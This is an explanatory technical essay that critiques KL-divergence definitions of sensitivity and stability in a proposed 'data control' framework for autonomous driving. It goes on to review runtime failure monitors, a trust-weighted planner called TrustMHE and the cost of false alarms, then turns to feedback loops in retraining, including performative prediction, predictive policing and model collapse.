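(α − ε)·δ/τ < D_KL(P_λ₁(Y|X) ‖ P_λ₂(Y|X)) < (α + ε)·δ/τ.

The KL divergence between the two behaviours must grow in proportion to the change in circumstances. Ullrich and colleagues suggest checking how a car's decision changes when a child on the pavement behaves slightly differently.

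Suppose a planner lowers its intended speed by 1 metre per second for every metre the child moves closer to the road. Its output is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second, and the threshold is 1 metre. The definition should surely accept this steady response. When the child moves δ metres closer, the KL divergence between the planner's old and new outputs is δ²/2, which is 0.5 at the threshold, so the engineer sets α = 0.5 and allows a tolerance of 0.1.

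| Child comes nearer by | Planned speed falls by | KL divergence | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 2 m | 2 m/s | 2.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 3 m | 3 m/s | 4.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

The planner fails because the divergence grows with the square of the change, while the limits grow only in proportion to it. If the divergence is α at the threshold, it is 4α at twice the threshold, where the upper limit is 2(α + ε). The planner therefore passes only if ε > α, which makes the lower limit negative. KL divergence is never negative, so the lower limit then excludes nothing, and a planner that ignored the child completely would also pass.

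The engineer can partly avoid this by setting α above the divergence at the threshold. With α = 1 and ε = 0.6, the permitted range is 0.4 to 1.6 at 1 metre and 1.2 to 4.8 at 3 metres, so the planner passes at every distance in the table. But for changes of up to R times the threshold, this works only if (α + ε)/(α − ε) is greater than R, so a wider range of circumstances requires a looser requirement.

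A planner with a different response would have the same problem. If three positions of the child are each just over one threshold from the next, and the planned speed falls by at least d at each move, then it falls by at least 2d over both. The divergence over both moves is therefore at least four times the smaller of the two single-move divergences, while the limits only double. Any planner that slows at both moves and outputs a single Gaussian of fixed spread therefore needs ε to be more than a third of α. One that slows and then speeds up again needs an even larger tolerance.

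Taking the square root gives a measure that grows in proportion to δ. For Gaussians of equal spread, √(2·D_KL) is the difference between the means in standard deviations. But it still depends on how confident the planner is. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the KL divergence, even though the car drives at the same speeds. If the planner outputs one definite speed, any change makes the divergence infinite. Comparing the planned speeds in metres per second is simpler.

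This would also restore the sign, which KL divergence discards. A planner that speeds up by 1 metre per second for every metre the child approaches has the same divergences as the one in the table, so the definition gives the same result for both, whatever values the engineer chooses for α, ε and τ.

Software testers already have a way to specify the direction in which an output should change. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a known way and check how the output changes, so they don't need to know the correct output for every scene. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the rule that a car should slow down if a pedestrian appears at the roadside. It also includes rules that the output should stay the same, such as a car's steering when the tester alters the size of the obstacle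 it is avoiding. One test suite can therefore check sensitivity with the first kind of rule and robustness with the second. *AutoMT* (2025) uses a language model to turn traffic regulations into such rules, for example that a car approaching an intersection should slow down when the tester adds a red light.

These rules fix the direction of a change in speed but not its size, so a planner that slowed by a centimetre per second would comply. The size has to come from the car's physics. If the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, it needs 12 metres to stop from 12 metres per second and 6.75 metres to stop from 9 metres per second. If a child might step out 6.75 metres ahead, the planner should choose at most 9 metres per second, and less to allow for its reaction time. Such a limit also works for yes-or-no factors, such as whether today is a school day, for which δ/τ has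 no natural meaning.

### Stability

The definition of stability applies only to systems with an internal memory. Let

D[t] = D_KL(P(Y|X)ₜ ‖ P(Y|X)ₜ₋₁)

be the amount by which the system's behaviour changed in the latest step. The system is stable if D[t+1] − D[t] ≤ 0 at all times except those at which a disturbance occurs. One of the examples that Ullrich and colleagues give is a predictor that has to cope when something blocks its view. If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the changes in the predictor's behaviour should diminish afterwards.

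Suppose the pedestrian stops behind the van, and the car's tracker keeps estimating his distance from the point where he disappeared, which is truly zero. The estimate is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so D[t] is half the square of the latest change in its mean. One tracker's mean drifts by 0.5 metres at every step. Another's follows 0.9ᵗ·cos(60°·t), oscillating around zero with shrinking swings.

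| Step | Drifting mean (m) | D[t] | Swinging mean (m) | D[t] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 1.000 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.450 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.125 | −0.405 | 0.366 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.125 | −0.729 | 0.052 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.125 | −0.328 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.295 | 0.194 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.125 | 0.531 | 0.028 |

The drifting tracker counts as stable because its D[t] never rises. Yet at ten steps a second, its estimate of the pedestrian's position is 20 metres off after four seconds, and the error grows without limit. The swinging tracker settles on the right answer but counts as unstable, because its D[t] rises at steps 2, 4 and 5.

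Requiring D[t] to fall at every step would not be enough. If the estimate moves by 1/t metres at step t, then D[t] = 1/(2t²), which always falls. Yet the estimate has moved a total of 5.2 metres after 100 steps and 9.8 metres after 10,000, and this total grows without limit.

The exemption for disturbances creates another gap. Suppose a disturbance every ten steps pushes the tracker's estimate 1 metre further off, and the estimate does not change in between. D[t] is zero between disturbances, so the tracker passes, but after twenty disturbances its estimate is 20 metres off. In busy traffic something may change at every step, and then the condition would never apply.

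### Why KL divergence between steps is not a Lyapunov function

Ullrich and colleagues modelled their condition on Lyapunov's. They argue that the KL divergence qualifies as a Lyapunov function because it depends on the system's whole state and is never negative.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) sets out the conditions a Lyapunov function V must meet for systems that move in steps. Besides never increasing, V must be zero at an equilibrium, a point where the system would remain, and strictly positive everywhere else nearby.

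A Lyapunov function has to be strictly positive away from the equilibrium so that a low V means the system is near it. Ullrich and colleagues' version requires only V ≥ 0, and a function that is zero everywhere satisfies that for any system, including one that doubles its error at every step. D[t] measures something like speed rather than distance from a fixed place, so it is zero whenever the behaviour stops changing, even if a tracker has frozen 20 metres from the pedestrian.

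P(Y|X) also probably doesn't reveal the whole state. Part of a system's memory may change for a long time before it affects any output, and D[t] would stay at zero throughout.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines stability and robustness relative to a desired set of states. A stable system tends to return to the set after a disturbance, and a robust one stays inside it despite disturbances. These definitions are much less formal than data control's, but they include a reference point, which data control's formulas lack.

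### Repairs

The obvious repair is to measure the divergence from a chosen reference distribution P*. With P* centred on the pedestrian's true position, the drifting tracker has a divergence of 0.125·t², which reaches 12.5 after ten steps, so it now fails, as it should. But the swinging tracker has divergences of 0.5, 0.101, 0.082 and then 0.266, so a rule that the divergence must never rise would still reject it.

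A better rule allows temporary rises beneath a falling ceiling:

D_KL(Pₜ ‖ P*) ≤ C·rᵗ·D_KL(P₀ ‖ P*), with r below 1.

The swinging tracker satisfies this bound with C = 1 and r = 0.81. Bof and colleagues prove that a true Lyapunov function exists if the system's equations are smooth and every path starting near the equilibrium satisfies a bound of this kind.

For the swinging tracker, it is possible to write one down. Its mean follows m(t+1) = 0.9·m(t) − 0.81·m(t−1), so its state consists of the last two estimates, not just the latest. The function

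V = m(t)² − 0.9·m(t)·m(t−1) + 0.81·m(t−1)²

is positive unless both estimates are zero, and every step multiplies it by 0.81. From step 1 it runs 0.608, 0.492, 0.399 and so on. The swings disappear because V includes the direction in which the estimate is moving. A real tracker's memory may contain thousands of numbers and follow no equation that anyone has written down, which makes such a function far harder to find.

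If no reference is available, engineers could require the steps to shrink by a fixed factor. An estimate that first moves 0.5 metres, and then at most 0.9 times as far at each step as at the one before, can never move more than 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 metres in total. To accept the swinging tracker too, the rule would again need a ceiling, √D[t] ≤ C·rᵗ. The ceiling guarantees that the behaviour settles, even for non-Gaussian distributions, because √(D[t]/2) limits how much any probability can change in a step. But the rule allows the behaviour to settle in the wrong place, so the frozen tracker still passes.

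People who monitor data streams for drift face the same choice. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) describes one detector that compares each stretch of data with the stretch just before it, and another that compares it with a fixed set from before any drift. The weakness of D[t] is familiar in this field. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that small comparison windows suit sudden changes but may miss gradual ones.

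In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) applied a reference of this kind to language models playing customers in simulated conversations. At each turn they measured the KL divergence of the model's predictions from those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, which they had given the customer's original goal. The divergence fluctuated around a finite level instead of growing steadily. For one model, reminders of the goal lowered the estimated level from 20.4 to 17.6. They estimated this level by fitting a line to the change in divergence at each turn against its current value, and took a negative slope as a sign that something pulls the model back. Noise alone can produce a negative slope, even if the underlying level is slowly rising, and conversations of about ten turns are too short to rule that out. Even a steady level may be bad if it is far from the reference.

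Choosing a reference is also difficult for a car, because the right answer changes as the pedestrian moves. In a simulator, the developer knows where the pedestrian is behind the van and can compare the tracker's estimate with that position at every step. On the road, the car can measure the tracker's error only when the pedestrian comes back into view.

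## Does monitoring and correcting a model in use make it safer?

A car can check some of its learned components soon after they produce an output. For example, it can compare a network's prediction of where a van will be in one second with the van's position a second later. Ullrich and colleagues use such checks in the operational part of data control. They propose three additions to a learned component: a way to keep planning when its inputs become unusable, an outside estimate of whether it still works properly, and a way to trust its predictions less after recent errors. They match each addition to a counterpart in control engineering, but call the resemblance figurative.

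### Imagining hazards when perception fails

A feedback controller corrects an error after it appears, while a feed-forward controller measures a disturbance and compensates before it causes an error. For example, a cruise controller with a map can open the throttle just before a hill.

The counterpart to data control starts with an out-of-distribution detector, which flags inputs unlike the model's training data. When the detector flags an input, Ullrich and colleagues suggest giving the car's planner an imagined scene rather than switching to a fallback or making an emergency stop. They argue that a fallback relying on the same blinded camera would have the same problem, and that a sudden stop can surprise other drivers. The car continually stores its recent inputs. After a flag, one module projects the last usable scene forward and adds plausible hazards from a store of expert knowledge.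 Another module estimates each hazard's probability, and a selector passes on those with the highest risk, meaning probability multiplied by severity.

Suppose the camera fails on a motorway. A car merging ahead might have a probability of 5% and a severity of 10, for a risk of 0.5. An oncoming car might have a severity of 100 but a probability of only 0.01%, for a risk of 0.01. So the planner would prepare a stop that leaves room for the merging car.

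The probabilities are the weak point. Ullrich and colleagues would estimate them by comparing the imagined scenes with the development data, but the detector has already flagged the current input as unlike those data. If the data contain no mattresses on the road, a mattress gets a probability near zero and the planner does not prepare for one. Feed-forward control works because the controller measures the disturbance, but this car can only estimate it. If the detector does not flag the input, the car drives on as normal.

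### Estimating reliability from outside

The next addition checks a component's inputs and outputs to detect when it fails to meet its specifications for robustness, sensitivity and stability. Ullrich and colleagues compare it to an observer, which estimates the unmeasured part of a plant's state. They treat safety and reliability as unmeasured states of the AI system that the car could estimate without access to the network's internals.

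An observer needs a model that links the hidden state to the measurements, but no equation describes how a network's outputs change when it becomes unreliable. Some failures also cannot be detected from the outputs alone. A pedestrian detector outputs no detections both when the road is empty and when it misses the only pedestrian. To tell these cases apart, the monitor has to find evidence of the pedestrian in the image, which the detector failed to do.

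Engineers can replace the missing equation with training data. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) trained small monitors to predict the errors of two driving networks. They evaluated the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. For the network that maps lanes, a monitor that used only the network's outputs scored 0.825, and one that used the network's internal features scored 0.780. For the network that plans the car's path, a monitor that used the planned path, the driving command and the car's motion scored 0.924, and one that used internal features scored 0.868. Adding the internal features to the other information did not clearly improve the results.

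This supports the idea that an outside view can be enough, at least for these two networks, but the monitors are still inaccurate. When Advani and colleagues discarded the 40% of images that the outputs-only monitor rated riskiest, 23% of the remaining images still had an average lane error of more than half a metre.

### Weighing a prediction by its record

Some laws already require monitoring of high-risk AI systems, but an alarm prevents harm only if it leads to a useful action. Data control's last addition links monitoring to action by combining two control methods. Moving horizon estimation repeatedly fits a model's state and parameters to recent measurements. Model predictive control uses a model to choose the best inputs over a coming period, applies the first of them, then plans again. In data control, the first method estimates how reliable a predictor has been, and the second plans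 more cautiously when reliability is low. Ullrich and colleagues note that it makes no difference to safety whether the predictor was wrong or another driver broke the rules.

Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen tested a version called TrustMHE in *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*. Their learned predictor produces six possible paths for each nearby road user and a confidence for each path. The fallback assumes that everyone keeps moving as they are now. The planner compares 200 candidate manoeuvres, and the cost of each in relation to other traffic is

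cost = ω·(cost according to the network) + (1 − ω)·(cost according to the fallback).

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1. At each planning step the system updates it by

ω_new = 0.25·ω_old + 0.75·2/(1 + eᵈ),

where d measures recent prediction error. To compute d, the system compares each predicted path with the real one, averages the distance between them over the horizon, weights it by the path's confidence and adds up the results. It then divides by the number of road users and by the number of paths per user, which is six.

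Suppose there is one other car, the six confidences add up to 1, and the weighted error is 3 metres. Then d = 3/6 = 0.5, and 2/(1 + e⁰·⁵) is about 0.755. If ω was 0.9, the new value is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.755 ≈ 0.79.

Weighting the six errors by their confidences already averages them, so dividing by six as well makes the system slow to reduce the network's weight. The same error would lower ω to 0.30 without the division. As it is, the weighted error has to stay at about 6.6 metres before the network and the fallback count equally. Averaging over road users can also hide a large error for the one that matters. If the network predicts nine cars perfectly and a tenth with an error of 12 metres, ω settles at 0.90, even if the tenth car is cutting in ahead.

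But the fallback can influence the planner even when ω is high. Suppose the network predicts that a van will stay in its lane and gives a manoeuvre a cost of 1, while the fallback predicts that the van will move into the car's path and gives the same manoeuvre a cost of 100. With ω = 0.79, the blended cost is about 22, so the planner will probably choose another manoeuvre. A safety filter protects the car differently, by checking each action before the car carries it out.

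TrustMHE is also simpler than its name suggests. Moving horizon estimation normally solves an optimisation problem at each step, but TrustMHE computes a smoothed average error instead. The paper acknowledges that it relaxes the requirement for optimisation.

### The simulation results

The experiment used closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's choices affected what happened next. It covered three scenarios, overtaking, a junction and urban traffic, and varied how the other drivers behaved. The planner ran in conservative, balanced and aggressive modes. The researchers made 144 runs without TrustMHE and 720 with it, because they tried five horizon lengths. Runs continued after a crash, so one run could contain several crashes.

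| Result | Without TrustMHE | With TrustMHE | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean crashes per run | 1.74 | 1.06 | 0.00003 |
| Runs without a crash | 36.1% | 50.6% | 0.002 |
| Mean progress along the route | 72.6% | 73.0% | 0.91 |
| Mean closest distance to another road user, crash-free runs only | 0.82 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if TrustMHE had no effect. Crashes fell by 39%, and about one run in seven became crash-free, with no measurable loss of progress, but about half the runs still included a crash. The scenarios were meant to be difficult, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving. The researchers stress that they tested for an improvement, not for an acceptable level of safety.

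The distances are harder to interpret. The researchers label them in centimetres, but that would mean half the crash-free runs without TrustMHE came within two millimetres of another road user, so metres seem more likely. Even in metres, the median closest distance with TrustMHE was only 25 centimetres. The comparison also leaves out every run with a crash, so if TrustMHE turns a crash into a near miss, that run is added to the crash-free group and lowers its average distance.

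It is also unclear what caused the improvement. The five horizons ranged from 1 to 30 steps, and their length made no detectable difference (p = 0.74). If a longer record of past errors helped, the longer horizons should probably have done better. The benefit may instead have come from consulting a second predictor, since any ω below 1 discourages manoeuvres that look dangerous under either prediction. A run with ω fixed at 0.8 would test this, and a run with the fallback alone would show whether the network helps at all. The researchers report neither, so the experiment is clearer evidence for blending two predictors than for estimating reliability.

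### Unfamiliar inputs and real failures

TrustMHE measures errors directly, shortly after they happen. An out-of-distribution detector has to assess an input before the right answer is known, and recent work suggests that it often measures something other than whether the input is unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors that rely on a classifier's internal features or on its uncertainty. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common detector that measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training examples scored an AUROC of only 0.537. The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so it gave both similar features. Detectors that rely on uncertainty can also fail, because a classifier may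 be uncertain about an ordinary but ambiguous image and confident about a strange one. Larger models and more data did not remove the problem.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss failures on familiar ones. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried to predict when an object detector would miss a person in ordinary photographs. Three out-of-distribution detectors scored between 0.525 and 0.543. On sketches, paintings, bad weather and other unusual images, they averaged between 0.52 and 0.69. Advani and colleagues found similar results for the lane-mapping network, where novelty scores alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73.

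Zimmermann and colleagues then trained a monitor on examples of missed people. The monitor compares the object detector's internal features with those of a second, general-purpose vision network, and it scored 0.929 on ordinary images and 0.803 on unusual ones. They set it to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. On ordinary images, the share of people found in the accepted images rose from 64.3% to 84.5%. With the same threshold in rain, snow and fog, the share rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted images. Training on failures helped, but it helped much less in bad weather, when a driver would most want a monitor.

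Results on physical robots vary just as widely. *ReAP* (2026) tested seven monitors on robots folding cloth, stacking plates and picking up cubes. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, ranged from 0.51 to 0.90. The best monitor for folding cloth scored 0.713, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate averaged 29%.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

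A false-alarm rate that looks low can still produce many alarms in use. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts collisions of Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulation, up to three seconds ahead. With a target of false alarms on 5% of safe frames, the monitor caught 15.2 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the best competing monitor in one scenario and 23.8 points more in another. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate would mean 30 false alarms per minute of safe driving, although many might come in clusters.

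A correct alarm can also come too late. Cheng and colleagues count an alarm as correct if it occurs at any time in the last three seconds before a collision, which they note does not guarantee enough time to intervene. The braking car from earlier, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 33 metres to stop. An alarm two seconds before impact leaves it 40 metres, but an alarm one second before leaves only 20.

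Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, tested directly whether acting on alarms helps. They simulated robot arms controlled by networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They saved the simulation at regular points and restarted it from those points to compare what happened when the robot carried on with what happened when it tried a recovery manoeuvre. They also calculated what was lost by stopping and starting again.

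One monitor raises an alarm when the robot arm has stopped making progress. In 1,000 attempts by one of the networks, about 137 fail and the monitor catches 121 of them. Stopping each of these early saves the equivalent of 0.09 resets, or about 11 in total. A false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot has to repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. The monitor therefore saves more than it wastes only if it raises fewer than nine false alarms in the 863 successful attempts, a rate of 1%. The actual rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms. On the two strongest networks, even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would need a false-alarm rate below 2.0 to 3.3% to save more than it wasted.

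On those networks, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could not show that any real monitor was better than never intervening. Where failures were more common, one type of monitor lowered the cost in three of six tests. The results also depended on how the robot could respond to an alarm. Of 66 failures by one network, 14 contained a point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding if it carried on. Adding the recovery manoeuvre raised that number to 34. No alarm could have prevented the other 32 failures with the responses available.

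These figures include only lost time, so the result does not apply directly to cars. Suppose each failure also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and an early stop prevented that damage. Under the same formula, the acceptable false-alarm rate for the monitor above would rise from 1% to about 50%. In traffic, though, a false alarm may itself cause a collision if the car brakes hard in front of another.

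### Thresholds that stop working

Engineers usually choose a monitor's threshold on recorded data, but the false-alarm rate often changes in use. In the robot-arm experiments, a threshold chosen to give 5% false alarms gave 7.25%, and another type of monitor with the same target averaged 26.5%. The monitor in *CURA* (2026), which watches AI agents operating a computer, had triple the false-alarm rate in a new setting. It also missed agents that failed quickly and without visible trouble.

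One remedy is to keep adjusting the threshold during operation. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) does this, and its false-alarm rate stayed at 8 to 9% in most simulated tests. The rate rose to between 19 and 37% when several changes combined and failures became frequent. In one set of tasks, the monitor gave an early warning in 48% of failing attempts, compared with 39% for a version that did not adapt.

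This monitor adjusts its threshold only after successful attempts. When it was allowed to adjust after every attempt, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but the share of failures it caught by the end of the attempt fell from 94% to 29%. The failures raised the threshold until most later failures no longer crossed it. An adaptive monitor is itself a feedback loop, and it needs a reliable signal of success as much as the model it monitors does.

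### Missed warnings on the road

Evidence from public roads is more limited. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system. Tesla's cars have a monitor that should detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either did not detect the problem or gave no warning until just before impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine.

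These cases show that such a monitor can fail in common conditions, but not how often it does. About 2.4 million cars had the driver-assistance system, and NHTSA does not say how often the monitor warned drivers in time. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting of crashes. The investigation was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA wrote to Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that poor visibility had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

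## What happens when a model's outputs change the data it later learns from?

Suppose a car maker keeps retraining its planner on data from its own fleet. If the planner predicts that other drivers will cut in, it leaves a larger gap to the car ahead, which leads more drivers to cut in. The next batch of data contains more cut-ins, so the retrained planner leaves an even larger gap. A monitor that compared predictions with events might find nothing wrong, because the predicted cut-ins do happen.

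Data control offers little help with feedback loops. Ullrich and colleagues describe AI systems as "mostly exposed to their environment", and their principle of statistical dynamics has no separate term for the system's own output. An analyst could treat the output as an intervention or as part of the environment, but that would hide how changing the model changes the data. The EU AI Act does have a clause on feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning.

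### Retraining as a loop with a gain

Let θ be the number of cut-ins that the planner expects per 100 kilometres. Suppose that the actual average is 10 + εθ, because ten would happen anyway and each expected cut-in causes ε more through the larger gap. Retraining sets θ to the average in the latest data, so

θ(t+1) = 10 + ε·θ(t).

| Round of retraining | Prediction with ε = 0.5 | Prediction with ε = 1.1 |
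|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 21 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 19.99 | 185 |

With ε = 0.5, the only prediction that comes true is 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20, and each round halves the prediction's distance from 20. This is the scalar feedback loop again, with ε as the multiplier, or gain. With ε = 1.1, the predictions grow until something outside the equation stops them.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general theory of such loops. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ(z;θ) be the model's loss on a data point z. A model is performatively stable if no other model has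 a lower average loss on the data that the stable model itself produces:

θ_PS = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z;θ)], with z drawn from D(θ_PS).

It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would produce:

θ_PO = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z;θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is stable if retraining it on the data its outputs have influenced gives the same model back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can confirm that a model is stable with data from that model alone, but to confirm that it is optimal, the developer would need to know how the world would respond to every alternative model.

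Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The constants have these meanings:

- ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models differ by some amount, their data distributions differ by at most ε times that amount. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one must shift the data to turn one distribution into the other.
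- β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. High curvature means that a small change in the data moves the best model only slightly.

Each pass through the loop multiplies the difference between two models by at most εβ/γ, so the condition keeps the gain below 1. For squared error, β = γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1, as in the table.

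The curvature matters even when the data barely respond to the model. Perdomo and colleagues construct a case with no curvature in which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is, because the slightest change in the data moves the best model from one end of its range to the other. The loss of a large neural network is not generally strongly convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't cover these networks.

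Some loops have no stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a side road when an app puts the chance of a jam above one half, and crowd onto it otherwise. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, which causes a jam. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how economists in the 1950s showed that a published prediction can still come true if the outcome depends on it continuously. In the example, the drivers' behaviour jumps at one half, so no such prediction exists.

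### Accurate predictions with bad effects

At 20 cut-ins per 100 kilometres, the planner's predictions are right on average, so retraining would not change them. But half of those cut-ins happen only because the planner predicts them.

Choosing the performatively optimal model may not help. Perdomo and colleagues show the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin, and the same mathematics can describe loans. Suppose that, if the bank's predictions had no effect, 60% of applicants with weak credit records and 40% of those with strong records would default. Each prediction above 50% raises the group's actual default rate by a fifth of the difference, and each prediction below 50% lowers it in the same way. The stable model predicts 62.5% for the group with weak records, and 62.5% default. The optimal model predicts 66.7%, although only 63.3% then default. Exaggerating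 the difference between the groups makes their actual default rates differ more, so the outcomes are easier to predict and the average squared error falls from 0.2344 to 0.2333.

A model can become more accurate by changing the data to fit its predictions, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Developers therefore need a requirement for how predictions affect people, separate from the requirement for accuracy.

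### Patrols and purchases

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied software that sends police where past records show the most crime. Officers record the crimes they find on patrol, and the software learns from those records. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. If B has 60% of the records, it receives 60% of the visits and supplies

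0.6 × 11 / (0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 10) ≈ 62%

of the new records. Its share keeps rising, and Ensign and colleagues prove that it ends at 100%. If the two rates are equal, the share settles at a random value that depends on the initial records.

They also simulated patrols in Oakland, using past incident counts and estimates of drug use. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the busier of two areas, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Giving equal weight to crimes that residents reported made the error much smaller. The researchers' formula, which ignores the fading of old records, would give the busier area about 60%.

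Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more records from places that receive more patrols. If police make 90% of their visits to A and 10% to B, the software drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. With equal crime rates, 90 records from A and 10 from B become 9 from each. In the simulations, this brought the shares close to the correct values, including when it was applied to the inputs of PredPol, a commercial program, although the PredPol runs remained noisy. The method assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect true crime rates, which the researchers doubt. The results also come from simulated patrols, so they show what effects the software's logic can produce, but not how often police forces have experienced such effects.

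Recommender systems can have opposite effects on individuals and on the whole group. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated several recommenders using Amazon purchase data. The feedback loop made individual customers' purchases more diverse, but it reduced diversity across all customers and concentrated demand on a few popular items. With some recommenders, customers' purchases also became more alike. A shop that tracked only the variety in each customer's purchases would have seen an improvement and missed the overall loss of diversity. Real customers might respond differently from simulated ones.

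### Models trained on their own text

The feedback loop is more direct when a language model's output becomes training text for the next model. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested this on medical records. They trained a first model on real records and used it to generate new ones. They then went back to the original pretrained model, trained it only on the generated records, and repeated the process for four generations. Because they started from the original model each time, any decline came from the data and not from excessive training.

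In an experiment with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 216,307 radiology reports, the vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200, and the sampled reports no longer mentioned masses, nodules or fractures. On a separate set of 790 clinical notes, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 17 to 787 on real notes, while the models grew more confident about generated notes. Across the study, the rate of falsely reassuring reports tripled to 40%.

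A larger model, Qwen3-8B, failed differently. On notes about glaucoma patients, its vocabulary grew from 11,195 to 37,456 words because it added irrelevant words, while the terms that distinguish types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. Monitoring for a shrinking vocabulary would not have detected this. However, the experiment is harsher than hospital practice because the later generations received no new human-written notes.

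In principle, training on generated text need not degrade a model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that a model that perfectly fitted an unlimited amount of its own output would stay the same. Models degrade because samples are limited and fitting is imperfect. If a disease appears in one report in 1,000, a batch of 1,000 generated reports has a 37% chance of not mentioning it, in which case the next model cannot learn about it. The loop has a gain of exactly 1, so it passes errors on uncorrected, and each generation adds new ones.

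He and colleagues found that generating more synthetic records did not prevent the decline. More records should have helped if small samples were the only cause, so imperfect fitting probably matters too. Mixing in real records and filtering for quality preserved diversity.

### How much real data is enough

Adding new real data to each training set reduces the gain, the factor by which each round multiplies the existing error. In Hardt's analysis, which assumes unlimited samples, the gain is λ when a fraction λ of each training set comes from the latest model and the rest is new real data. If imperfect training also adds an error of at most w each round, the total error settles to at most w/(1 − λ), which is 2w when half the data are real and 10w when a tenth are.

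The share of real data can even shrink over time, provided it does not shrink too fast. Under Hardt's formula, the initial error eventually disappears if the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, but half of it remains if they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for repeated estimates of a Gaussian distribution. Its review of earlier work also finds that quality falls without limit when each generation's data replace the previous generation's, but that the loss stays bounded when developers keep the old data and add to them.

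Keeping all the old data protects against new errors but makes existing ones slow to correct. If a tenth of the data added each round is real, Hardt's result implies that halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. If developers instead discard the old data each round and a tenth of each new set is real, halving the error takes seven rounds. The slow correction agrees with the finding in *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) that accumulating data cannot improve performance over successive rounds.

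*Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. Hardt asks a different question, whether repeated training drifts away from the real distribution. The first result seems far more pessimistic, but the two are compatible because a model can stop improving without collapsing.

Using these results requires a dependable supply of real data. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the collapse-prevention methods it reviews assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labels. Someone collecting text from the web may have none of these. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how watermarks could help filter out generated text. This works only for text whose generator adds them.

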